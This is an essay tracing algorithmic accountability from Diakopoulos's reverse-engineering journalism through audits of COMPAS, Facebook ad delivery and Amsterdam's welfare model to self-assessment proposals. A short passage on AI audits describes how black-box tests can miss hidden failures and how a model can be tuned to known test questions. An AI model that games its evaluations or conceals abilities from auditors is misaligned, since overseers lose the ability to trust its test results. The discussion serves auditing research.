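# Algorithmic accountability: from Nicholas Diakopoulos's journalism to the oversight of AI

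## What Diakopoulos proposed: investigating algorithms through inputs and outputs

Algorithmic accountability means that the people and organisations behind an algorithm have to explain, justify and answer for what it does. The issue arises wherever software ranks, sorts or screens, including in search engines, online shops, the scoring of schoolteachers, the supervision of parolees and, more recently, the large AI models that companies offer for almost any purpose. People use the phrase in different ways. Reporters and academics usually mean testing a system from outside and publishing the results. In a run of bills before the US Congress, it means that companies must assess their own systems. Theorists of accountability tend to reserve "accountability" for cases where some body can demand an explanation and impose consequences if it is poor.

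Algorithmic accountability reporting, the journalists' form of algorithmic accountability, got its name and much of its early method from Nicholas Diakopoulos, a computer scientist who studies journalism. He sketched the idea in October 2013 in *Rage against the algorithms* (2013), a guest post on mathbabe, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's blog. That December he presented a draft paper at Columbia University's journalism school. O'Neil, one of three panellists, announced the event on mathbabe in *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2013). Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, where he was a fellow, published the finished report, *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting* (2014), in February 2014, going by the date on slides from ONA (2014), that year's Online News Association conference. A journal version appeared in *Digital Journalism*, online in November 2014 and in print in 2015,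 as part of a special issue that the journalism scholar Seth Lewis edited and introduced in *Journalism in an Era of Big Data* (2014).

### Four decisions and two kinds of error

Diakopoulos defines an algorithm as a series of steps for solving a problem or reaching a defined outcome, such as long division or a recipe. He considers only algorithms that run on computers, because those can affect very large numbers of people, and he sees their power in autonomous decision-making. Even when a human official approves the result, the software has already directed that official towards some of the facts and perhaps towards one recommended answer. To find where this happens, Diakopoulos divides the software's work into four elementary decisions.

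Prioritising puts some things ahead of others. New York City ranked buildings for fire-code inspection this way, and the share of inspections that led to eviction orders from unsafe dwellings rose from 13% to 70%. Classifying places a case in a category. YouTube's Content ID scans every uploaded video and marks it as containing copyrighted music or not. Associating links one thing to another. Diakopoulos cites an IBM white paper in which software for social service agencies connects a would-be foster parent to a brother with a felony conviction through a shared address and phone number. IBM concludes that approving the man "is not recommended". Filtering includes or excludes information. The Chinese social network Weibo uses computers to censor posts before publication and pass the doubtful ones to a human. Real systems chain these steps. A search engine associates pages with a query and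 then ranks them, and a Content ID classification can lead straight to the removal of a video.

Classification can produce two kinds of error. A false positive wrongly puts a case in a category, as when Content ID marks a video as infringing even though its use of the music is legally fair. A false negative wrongly leaves a case out, as when Content ID passes a video that does infringe. A designer can make either error rarer, but this usually makes the other more common.

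Choosing how strict to make a copyright filter is a value judgement, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 uploads infringe. A strict setting catches 950 of them but also takes down 900 lawful videos, while a lenient one catches 700 and takes down 100 lawful videos. The strict setting therefore stops 250 more infringements and removes 800 more lawful videos. It is better only if one missed infringement matters more than 3.2 wrongful removals (800 divided by 250), and more data cannot settle whether it does. A record company and an amateur film-maker will probably disagree, and whoever set the threshold has already taken a side, perhaps without noticing. That is why Diakopoulos wants reporters to ask whether errors that an algorithm's creator finds acceptable do the public a disservice. It is also why he insists on treating algorithms as made by people, who chose the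 criteria, labelled the training data and set the thresholds, and who can explain those choices.

### Why disclosure falls short

Diakopoulos has practical doubts about making operators, the companies and agencies that build or use these systems, publish how the systems work, but he does not dismiss the idea. He notes that disclosure has worked well for restaurant inspection scores and car safety tests, though nutrition labels have done much less for public health. Companies guard trade secrets and have little reason to release anything that would hurt their sales or reputation. Government agencies can also withhold third-party software built into their systems, because the federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets. Some government code is so old that a reporter who obtained it might need an obsolete computer to run it.

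Disclosing how an algorithm works can also make it less effective. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it, and a search engine that published its ranking criteria would be showing spammers how to manipulate its results. Algorithms also take far more work to explain, and more to understand, than datasets, which an agency can publish as a spreadsheet with a note explaining the columns.

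Diakopoulos also points to weak enforcement. A 2007 US law requires federal agencies to report on their data mining. In its 2012 report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said it had done none, which Diakopoulos contrasts with Edward Snowden's leaks about data mining at the National Security Agency. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the sentence he quotes covers the director's own office and the leaks concerned a different agency. But his general point, that an operator reporting on itself unchecked can leave out what it likes, doesn't depend on this example.

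### Two black boxes

His alternative, which he means to complement disclosure, is reverse engineering: working out how a system behaves by examining it from outside. A black box is a system whose inner workings the investigator cannot see. But an algorithm always has an input and an output, so the box has what Diakopoulos calls "two little openings". An investigator who varies the inputs in enough ways and watches the outputs can piece together a theory of how one becomes the other without reading any code. (He immediately softens "theory" to "or at least a story", which is fair warning about how firm the results will be.)

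How much this method reveals depends on what the investigator can see. Diakopoulos describes two main cases. In the first, both inputs and outputs are fully observable, typically because the algorithm has a public API, an interface through which a program can send queries and record the answers. In the second, which he considers more common for data journalists, only the outputs are visible. His example is New York City's ranking of about 15% of its teachers by a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much each had contributed to pupils' learning. News organisations obtained the scores through a freedom-of-information request, and analysis showed a correlation of only 24% between a teacher's scores for different classes or pupils. This showed that the scores were noisy, but outsiders couldn't tell why because the data and criteria behind them stayed hidden. He also recognises an intermediate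 case, in which an algorithm runs on public data but outsiders can't tell which parts of the data matter.

### From target to story

An investigator first chooses a target by considering how many people the algorithm affects, how seriously it affects them, whether it might discriminate, and whether its mistakes could harm the public. In practice, Diakopoulos looks for a bad decision, meaning an output that violates an expectation of how the algorithm should work. The cause might be a bug, an incidental programming choice or a deliberate design.

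The reporter next has to choose a sample of inputs, using the question under investigation to narrow the endless possibilities. The sample has to resemble what real users encounter. Diakopoulos prefers experiments, in which the investigator sets the inputs, to datasets collected by somebody else, because an experiment can address a particular question directly. An experiment may not be possible or appropriate when the inputs are actual people, whom a reporter sometimes cannot or should not simulate.

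The reporter then has to find the story in what may be thousands of results. One way to filter them is to test statistically whether, for example, prices vary more than chance would explain. Reporters can also check the results against a law or social norm, or compare rivals such as Google and Bing. False positives and false negatives are good places to look. Reporters still need to investigate intent through interviews and documents. Scott Klein, an editor at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, told Diakopoulos that he had considered using a computer to detect gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for partisan gain. He dropped the idea because gerrymandering "is a motive, not a shape".

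### Five investigations

The clearest of the five cases is Diakopoulos's own, published in Slate in August 2013 as *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms*. Google and Bing had both said publicly that they kept certain material out of the suggestions that appear as a user types, so he had a stated rule to test. He sent each search engine 110 sex-related words, drawn from academic linguists and the slang site Urban Dictionary, and treated a word as blocked if it returned no suggestions. Then he tried the words again with "child" in front.

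Diakopoulos found that the filters blocked suggestions for some harmless queries and let some harmful suggestions through. Bing offered nothing for "homosexual", and a Microsoft spokesperson explained that "seemingly benign queries can lead to adult content". On both engines, some of the "child" queries produced suggestions leading towards child sexual abuse material, which the filters most needed to catch. For violence, he put 348 verbs from a Random House word list into phrases such as "How to X" and ran them on Google. Of about 14,000 results, he kept only those that mentioned people or animals, which left fewer than 1,000 to read. These included suggestions about dismembering a human body and poisoning a cat.

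An empty list is indirect evidence, however, and it misses subtler filtering. Google looked stricter than Bing by the number of blocked words, but Bing often removed only the indecent suggestions, or treated the query as a typing error and suggested something wholesome. A test for empty lists counts neither as a block. The results could also go out of date quickly because, according to Slate, Google updated its algorithm hundreds of times a year.

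The APIs also returned suggestions that users never saw. Google's returned 20 when users saw four or ten, and Bing's returned 12 when users saw eight, so Diakopoulos left the unseen ones out of his story. Michael Keller of *The Daily Beast* had a worse version of this problem. He wanted to know which mistyped words the iPhone would not correct, such as "abortion" and "rape". He ran a large dictionary through an iPhone API and collected the words it did not correct, but later noticed that the phone corrected some of them when he typed them in directly. So he ran an iPhone simulator on a number of computers, with scripts that typed each word as a person would and clicked on it to check for a correction. If he had published the API results alone, he would have wrongly accused Apple of withholding some corrections.

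For its price tests, published in December 2012, the *Wall Street Journal* had no API to query. Reporters instead loaded shopping sites through proxy servers, which made their visits appear to come from different parts of the country, and used cookies to build profiles of imaginary customers. They first measured how much an item's price varied by location, then analyzed the sites where the variation was not random more closely. They found that Staples, Home Depot, Rosetta Stone and Orbitz adjusted prices based on factors such as location, browsing history or the use of a mobile browser. At Staples, distance to a rival's store explained about 90% of the pricing pattern.

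By switching the apparent location, the reporters could show that location changed the price. But they could not move a rival's store and hold everything else about the neighbourhood fixed, so the 90% figure shows a very strong correlation but does not prove which feature of location Staples used. Shops also run experiments in which they show different visitors different versions of a page, and to an outsider the differences look like noise. Diakopoulos advises anyone who suspects that an algorithm is changing quickly to send all the inputs at the same time.

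The *Journal* also investigated executives who trade shares under preset plans. A plan's rules can depend on dates, share prices or competitors' announcements, but not on inside information. The newspaper collected millions of the forms that executives file with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they trade. Rob Barry, one of the reporters, used clustering and Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random trials that show what chance alone would produce) to find plans outside the normal range.

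Diakopoulos classes this case as "fully observable" because the prices and timing of the trades were on record. That seems wrong, since the plans themselves were hidden and he concedes that reporters had to guess which other inputs they contained. Elsewhere he lists the trading plans, along with campaign emails, as an example of having to rely on guesswork. They fit much better in his in-between category. The problem is that "observable" covers both seeing an input and being able to set it. He could do both with autocomplete, but the *Journal* could see only one input, timing, and couldn't set any. It also couldn't see the input that mattered most to the story, which was whatever an executive knew when drawing up the plan. Lucky timing is a reason to be suspicious about what the executive knew, but it isn't proof.

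### How Message Machine went wrong

The remaining case, ProPublica's Message Machine, began during the 2012 presidential campaign, when Dan Sinker of the Knight-Mozilla OpenNews project noticed that the Obama campaign was sending slightly different versions of the same email to different people. The campaign would not explain why. ProPublica asked readers to forward their emails and answer a survey about themselves, and used the answers in place of the campaign's hidden data. ProPublica reported that more than 600 readers supplied over 30,000 emails.

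Software sorted the emails into mailings and versions, then fitted decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions about the recipients (which state, what income, under 44 or not) chosen to predict who got which version. ProPublica added one more variable, a "donation signal", which it inferred from the emails rather than the survey answers. For example, some emails contained a quick-donate box that only previous donors would see. The donation signal was the most common predictor.

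ProPublica once wrongly reported that the campaign was targeting by age. Klein told Diakopoulos that the variable was really donation history, which correlated with age. To illustrate the mistake with invented numbers, suppose that a mailing list holds 100 donors, 80 of them over 50, and 100 non-donors, 30 of them over 50. The campaign sends version A only to donors. Of the 110 people over 50, 80 (73%) get version A, compared with 20 of the other 90 (22%). A reporter who knows everyone's age but nobody's donation history sees a gap of about 50 percentage points and concludes that the campaign is targeting older people. The gap disappears when donors and non-donors are examined separately, because every donor gets version A and no non-donor does, whatever their age.

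ProPublica gave a different explanation in a published correction, apparently about the same email. In January 2013 it removed a paragraph from *Message Machine Starts Providing Answers* after Amelia Showalter, the campaign's director of digital analytics, said that the email had gone to "random segments" of the list and that the campaign almost never targeted fundraising emails by age. If that is right, the software had fitted a rule to a pattern produced by chance, not by a hidden variable, and data on donations would not have fixed the error.

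ProPublica's checks on its models did not rule this out. It trusted only models that scored above 0.90 on a standard measure of accuracy, but it tested them by holding back just one email from each version of a mailing. With two versions, random guessing would get both right one time in four, and the project had identified more than 2,000 mailings. ProPublica also pruned weak branches from its decision trees, which will have removed some flukes but probably not all.

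Diakopoulos's lesson holds on either account. A correlation between inputs and outputs is a statistically informed guess, and somebody still has to find out what explains it. Showalter could make her correction because she had worked inside the campaign and knew how it had sent the email.

### Legal risk, and journalism as a check

Anyone who uses these methods takes on some legal risk. Diakopoulos, writing about US law, identifies the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as the only statute that directly restricts reverse engineering, and it has exemptions. Software licences often forbid the practice as well, so a reporter may have to decide whether learning how an algorithm works is worth a breach of contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act worries him more. Andrew Auernheimer had received a 41-month prison sentence under that law for writing a script that collected customer information AT&T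 had inadvertently left on a public website. (An appeals court vacated the conviction in April 2014, shortly after the report came out, because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.) Diakopoulos advises reporters to see a lawyer first. He also raises the ethical concern that publishing how a ranking works may help people cheat it.

Another limit was that few journalists had the skills to do this work in 2014. Chase Davis, an editor at *The New York Times* who also taught journalism, doubted that algorithms could become a regular beat, because nothing tied the stories together. Diakopoulos's *Digital Journalism* paper, *Algorithmic Accountability*, is partly an answer to that doubt, because it presents the report's five cases as studies of a single method. It reuses the report's framework as well as its cases, so it adds little new evidence. The method is meant to bring out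 "the power structures, biases, and influences that computational artifacts exercise in society". Lewis saw it as a reversal of computational journalism, which had mostly meant building software to help tell stories, because journalists would now use the same skills to investigate other people's software.

Diakopoulos expects legislation to take a long time and suggests that journalists act as a check on algorithmic power while it takes shape. He asks them to publish their methods so that others can repeat the work. He hopes that experience will show which facts operators ought to disclose, whether to everyone or in confidence to an outside auditor. In the meantime, operators could choose whether to answer reporters. Microsoft defended its treatment of "homosexual", and Google said that it was always improving its filters. When ProPublica asked the Obama campaign about its digital strategy,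 the campaign declined to comment because it didn't want to give the other side "a heads-up".

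## Outside investigation: newsroom and academic audits

The best argument for relying on reporters and academics to audit an algorithm is that they don't need its operator's permission and have no obligations to it. A company that commissions an audit can narrow its scope or withhold the results, but it has no such control over a newspaper's investigation. Without outside audits, a tool may get little independent testing, as happened with criminal risk scores. In 2013 the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 tools for predicting reoffending, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Most had been through only one or two validity studies in the United States, often by the tools' own developers. Desmarais found no substantial body of research on racial bias in the scores, so ProPublica did its own analysis.

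### The COMPAS scores

COMPAS, a commercial program from Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. ProPublica reported in May 2016 that Northpointe had told reporters roughly what went into the formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

The reporters therefore had no code to read and no way to feed the program invented defendants. What they did have was Florida's open-records law. The sheriff's office in Broward County gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 scored before trial, matched names and birth dates to court and jail records, and counted anyone arrested for a new offence within two years as a reoffender. (In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.) They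 treated a score of 5 or more, which Northpointe labels medium or high risk, as a flag. For the defendants they could follow for two years, the results were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend: low score / flagged | 990 / 805 | 1,139 / 349 |
| Reoffended: low score / flagged | 532 / 1,369 | 461 / 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
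| Share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom COMPAS flagged as higher risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom COMPAS scored as low risk, was higher for white defendants.

Northpointe, later Equivant, rejected the finding of bias "unequivocally". Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* faults the reporters for using error rates that ignore how often each group reoffends. By the company's measure, COMPAS treated the groups alike, because flagged defendants reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. The bottom row of ProPublica's own table roughly supports this. Other critics found that each individual score also corresponded to about the same risk in both groups. Judges have good reason to care about that,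 since they see the score but don't know who will reoffend, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate instead.

### Why both could be right

The statistician Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were quarrelling over quantities that a single equation ties together:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

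Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend, so p/(1 − p) is the number of reoffenders for each person who does not reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags for each right one. FNR is the false negative rate, so 1 − FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool catches. Multiplying the three terms cancels everything except the number of wrong flags per non-reoffender, which is the false positive rate, FPR. The equation holds for any tool that sorts people into two categories, however it does so.

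In an invented example, a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 50% and 40%. It flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group it correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 other people, for a false positive rate of 200/500, or 40%. In the second it correctly flags 240 of 400 and wrongly flags 160, for a rate of 160/600, or about 27%. The tool is equally reliable in both groups by Northpointe's measure, but people who don't reoffend are much more likely to be flagged in the first. A designer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40% while keeping the flags equally reliable, but only by flagging 90% of its reoffenders. The false negative rates would then be 40% in the first group and 10% in the second.

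In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. As long as these rates differ and some flags are wrong, no tool can equalise the PPV and both error rates. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and the choice between these standards depends partly on what officials do with the score. A wrong flag does serious harm if it leads to jail, but may even be a benefit if it leads to a place on a support programme. An audit can measure the disparity but cannot determine which standard to apply, and the auditor's independence does not help with that choice.

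ProPublica also made mistakes. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag raises the odds that someone will reoffend. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, so a flag did carry more information about a white defendant. But the response wrongly concluded that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. In ProPublica's table, 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants, because white defendants started from lower odds.

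ProPublica made a bigger mistake in assembling its two-year data. Correcting it cuts the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the headline finding still holds. Putting the corrected base rate into Chouldechova's equation, with the error rates unchanged, lowers the PPV from 61% to about 52% for defendants as a whole. ProPublica had posted its data and calculations online, as Diakopoulos had asked reporters to do.

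A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the base rates are skewed, and so is every figure that depends on them.

### An older tradition than journalism

The audits that followed Diakopoulos's report used older methods. ProPublica took its comparison of error rates from Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who had used it in a 2006 study of another risk score and urged correctional facilities to check their own scores the same way. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), a paper for a conference held three months after Diakopoulos's report came out, traces the academic auditors' method to the 1970s, when economists at the US housing department began sending out testers to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Later researchers sent employers matched résumés under names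 such as Emily and Lakisha. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, a consistent difference in replies must be due to the name.

Sandvig and colleagues contrast algorithm audits with the housing studies, which estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, with little focus on any one landlord. A few companies dominate search and social media, so an algorithm audit usually has a named target. This makes it more like investigative reporting and more likely to provoke a dispute.

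Sandvig and colleagues describe five audit designs. In a code audit, researchers read the program itself. Sandvig and colleagues expect little from this, since expert programmers had argued in public about what Reddit's published ranking code did. A noninvasive user audit collects reports or results from ordinary users, which doesn't disturb the platform but makes causes hard to establish. In a scraping audit, a script sends repeated queries to the platform. A sock puppet audit uses scripts that pose as users, so the researcher can change one trait at a time. In a crowdsourced audit, which they consider the most promising design, recruits do the testing by hand.

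Legal risk was part of the reason for their preference. A lawyer had told one of the team that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, while a person paid to follow a script seemed to be acting legally. Outsiders may not need an operator's permission to audit its system, but in 2014 they could not be sure that an audit was legal.

Academics took the idea up quickly. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review for the social computing conference CSCW, Bandy (2021) found 62 audits of publicly used algorithms and sorted them by the main problem each investigated. Of these, 29 concerned distortion, as when a search engine favours certain news outlets, 21 concerned discrimination, and 12 concerned exploitation or misjudgement. The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of convention. Two coders agreed only moderately until they revised the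 scheme, then agreed completely on a sample of 12 studies. Bandy's search also gives a rough idea of Diakopoulos's influence. "Algorithmic accountability" was one of the search phrases, but none of the three papers whose citations Bandy followed up was by Diakopoulos.

Diakopoulos has since acknowledged the housing studies. In 2014, Chase Davis doubted that algorithms could become a regular beat. Diakopoulos replies in a later handbook chapter, *The Algorithms Beat*, that one is forming around four kinds of story: discrimination, mistaken predictions, breaches of laws or social norms, and misuse by people. COMPAS is an example of misuse as well as discrimination. Northpointe sold a version calibrated for women, but Broward County used the men's version on everyone. Of those rated high risk, 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men reoffended.

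Diakopoulos advises reporters to establish the harmful outcome before investigating the exact mechanism. This approach can leave the cause unknown, as it did in his own study of Uber in Washington, DC. He and a colleague found that waits were longer in neighbourhoods with more people of colour, even after they allowed for income, poverty and population density. But drivers choose where to go, so the study could not show that Uber's software caused the difference.

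### Testing Facebook's ad delivery

*Discrimination through optimization*, a CSCW paper by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), examined Facebook's ad delivery from outside the company. An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad. Facebook then runs an auction for each available slot, based on the bid and how relevant it expects the ad to be to the user. ProPublica had shown in 2016 that advertisers could exclude people by "ethnic affinity". Ali and colleagues asked whether the auction could skew an ad's audience even when the advertiser excluded nobody. The housing department had sued Facebook partly over this, and the company replied that the department had "no evidence".

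The team spent just over $8,500 on its own ads. They uploaded lists of randomly generated phone numbers to get comparable audiences, then ran competing versions of an ad at the same time, changing one thing between them. Budget alone affected who saw the ads. The cheapest campaigns reached an audience more than 55% male, and the most expensive less than 45%, apparently because women cost more to reach. Content had a far larger effect. With identical targeting, bodybuilding ads could go to an audience over 80% male and cosmetics ads to one over 90% female.

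To test whether the skew came from users clicking on different things, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while a computer could still read the picture. Delivery differed anyway. Users could not have been reacting to an image they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was very probably classifying it.

Race was harder to measure because Facebook does not report it. The team used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer race from Facebook's breakdown by location. They also built a second audience with the regions swapped to check for effects of geography. About a tenth of deliveries fell outside the chosen areas, regardless of the ad. In the most extreme cases, ads for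 lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black.

This is about as good as outside testing gets, because the researchers could set the inputs. The results also undercut a remedy Facebook had agreed to, which was to stop housing, job and credit advertisers from targeting by age, gender or ZIP code. That change does nothing about a skew that arises after the advertiser has chosen an audience. But the findings cover only the ads that Ali and colleagues ran themselves, and they leave it to lawyers to decide whether the skew is illegal.

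### How much can a black box show?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside testing misses too much. Black-box access, as they define it, lets the auditor choose the inputs, which ProPublica could not do with COMPAS. They contrast it with white-box access to a model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and with "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the developer's test results.

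Modern AI systems accept so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can easily miss a rare or deliberately hidden failure. A tester who sees only the final output also can't tell whether the model itself is safe or a filter is blocking its harmful responses. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem. An auditor with access to the model's weights can search for failures systematically, or retrain the model slightly to check for hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues note that Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021, recommended input-output auditing over access to source code. Companies may prefer these black-box audits because they reveal less about their systems.

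In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, mainly because the alternatives can be misleading on their own. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, so inspecting any of these shows only what a system might do, while querying the finished model shows what it does. Auditors can also use the same test on different systems without needing trade secrets, and can test situations that haven't come up yet.

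Cen and Alur concede that testing a system from the outside cannot reveal what its developers intended or how carefully they worked. Around 2017 Facebook's feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which promoted angry and unreliable posts. The public learned of this in 2021 from a whistleblower. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier look at the training procedure might have made the company justify the choice.

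So the two papers are closer than their titles suggest, since neither treats input-output testing as enough for every purpose. They disagree about how far to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. That is too strong, because a developer can tune a model to a known test, and Michael Keller had already shown in his iPhone project that an interface for programmers can return something different from what users see.

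Outside testing is also much better at catching a bad system than at clearing a good one, which suits reporters but should worry anyone who wants a certificate of safety. Ali and colleagues needed only enough ads to show a difference that chance could not explain. But if an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 typical questions and finds no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). For a service that answers a million questions a day, that would mean 3,000 dangerous answers daily. Someone trying to provoke dangerous answers would get them more often.

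### What audits have changed

Finding a fault in an algorithm does not oblige anyone to fix it. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms, and consultants and companies, and concluded that journalists' audits had the most impact. They credit newsrooms, for example, with the end of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich urban patients and with a settlement in which the US Justice Department made Facebook stop using an audience tool for housing ads. Many of the 341 academic audits they collected from 2018 to 2022 identified problems but went no further. Only 14% of the abstracts of product and model audits mentioned accountability.

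The ranking is plausible, but the comparison behind it is loose. Birhane and colleagues looked for documented changes in audit reports and related news stories, and counted effects as different as a fine, a redesign and press coverage of a neglected harm without scoring them on a common scale. They compared journalism from ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets in this field, with hundreds of ordinary academic conference papers. News stories are also a better record of journalism's effects than of academic work's. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that academic work can take years to have an effect, as it did with *Gender Shades*, a study of facial analysis software that eventually led to improvements in commercial systems. Credit is also hard to divide when several groups investigate the same system, as reporters, academics and the housing department did with Facebook's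 ads.

### Inside Amsterdam's welfare model

Reporters sometimes get much more access to a system than ProPublica had to COMPAS. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, examined all 315 inputs to a model that Rotterdam had used to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. It then worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw on Smart Check, a similar model in Amsterdam. In response to a records request, the city handed over several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

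Amsterdam had tried hard to avoid another scandal. Smart Check used 15 characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also chose a standard of fairness close to ProPublica's, under which wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups. The first version failed that standard. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and it wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city changed the weight it gave to different cases in the training data, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closed.

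Amsterdam then piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model flagged more people than intended, was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look, and was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It had passed its fairness test on old cases but failed on new ones, which warns auditors with any level of access that results from past cases may not hold.

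With inside access, the reporters ran the model themselves and confirmed the city's account of the early bias. They also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had missed this, and a spokesperson confirmed that nobody had checked for it.

They did not stop the project, though. The city had ended the pilot in November 2023, based on its own results, a year and a half before the story appeared. According to the same story, the 2023 investigation in Rotterdam forced that city to suspend its model, but Lighthouse Reports says the city used the rankings between 2017 and 2021, so Rotterdam may also have stopped before publication.

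Equal error rates would not have satisfied everyone. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had told the city to drop the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The wider argument has continued, and on 8 May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

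Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although the city's own tests had found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

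## Assessment by the operator: the Algorithmic Accountability Act bills

Amsterdam ended Smart Check because of its own tests, not the reporters' investigation. That is the main argument for making operators assess their own systems. An operator has the training data and the records of what later happened to people. It can test a system before anyone is affected and withdraw it if the results are bad. Outsiders usually have to wait for the harm and then guess at the cause. But the operator also has the most to lose from a bad result, so self-assessment depends on who sees the findings and what happens to a firm that hides them.

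### What an operator could disclose

Diakopoulos moved partly towards this view in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2016), an article for software engineers. He proposed five categories of information that operators might disclose, drawn from a 2015 workshop at Columbia with about 50 people from the news media and academia. "Human involvement" means the system's purpose and the people who control it. "Data" covers the data's accuracy, its gaps and how people labelled it. "The model" means the variables, their weights and the assumptions behind them. "Inferencing" covers error rates, with false positives and false negatives given separately. "Algorithmic presence" means telling people that an algorithm is in use and what it has filtered out.

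He thought that publishing all the source code would usually be "overkill" and that test results would tell the public more. He also thought that operators exaggerated the danger of people gaming a published formula. If credit agencies disclosed their criteria, he argued, people could improve their scores only by managing their money responsibly. (That is optimistic. People can also raise a score by being added to somebody else's old credit card account.)

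Diakopoulos still did not expect companies to volunteer damaging facts, because organisations use disclosure for "strategic impression management". He suggested that regulators compel disclosure, or at least require routine audits, for important decisions such as credit scoring.

Diakopoulos proposed a new law for government algorithms, the Freedom of Information Processing Act. The Freedom of Information Act covers only documents that already exist, so if an agency's software inferred something close to a person's race, used it in a decision and never stored it, no request could reveal it. Under the proposed law, members of the public could submit test data, such as two records identical except for race, and the agency would have to run the data through its algorithm and return the results.

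A Florida version of this law would have let ProPublica control the inputs to COMPAS, which it could not do. But Diakopoulos's two-record test would have found nothing, because COMPAS does not ask about race, so varying race could not affect the score. To compare the errors, ProPublica would still have needed records of real people, including whether they reoffended.

Diakopoulos, Sorelle Friedler and 11 others, two of them at Google and Microsoft, drafted a form of self-assessment for developers in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*. The five principles are responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. At the design stage, before launch and after launch, developers would answer questions on each principle, such as who is responsible if the product harms users. They would publish the statement when the system went live.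 The document also asks them to give outsiders an interface for testing the system and to allow automated audits in their terms of service. These measures would have removed some of the legal risk that worried academic auditors, but the statement is voluntary.

### Auditing from the inside

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) make a fuller case for doing this work inside the company. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. They argue that outside auditors can see only a model's outputs and usually arrive after launch. Internal auditors can inspect the training data and intermediate versions of the model, trace a fault to the decision that caused it, and recommend that the company abandon the product. They describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

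Raji and colleagues model their proposed framework on practices in aviation and medicine. Aircraft engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways a design might fail, and the consequences of each failure, before anyone builds it. Makers of medical devices keep a design history file that records each stage of development, including the risks they considered. The framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The paper illustrates the framework with invented products, so it doesn't show that the framework works in a real company.

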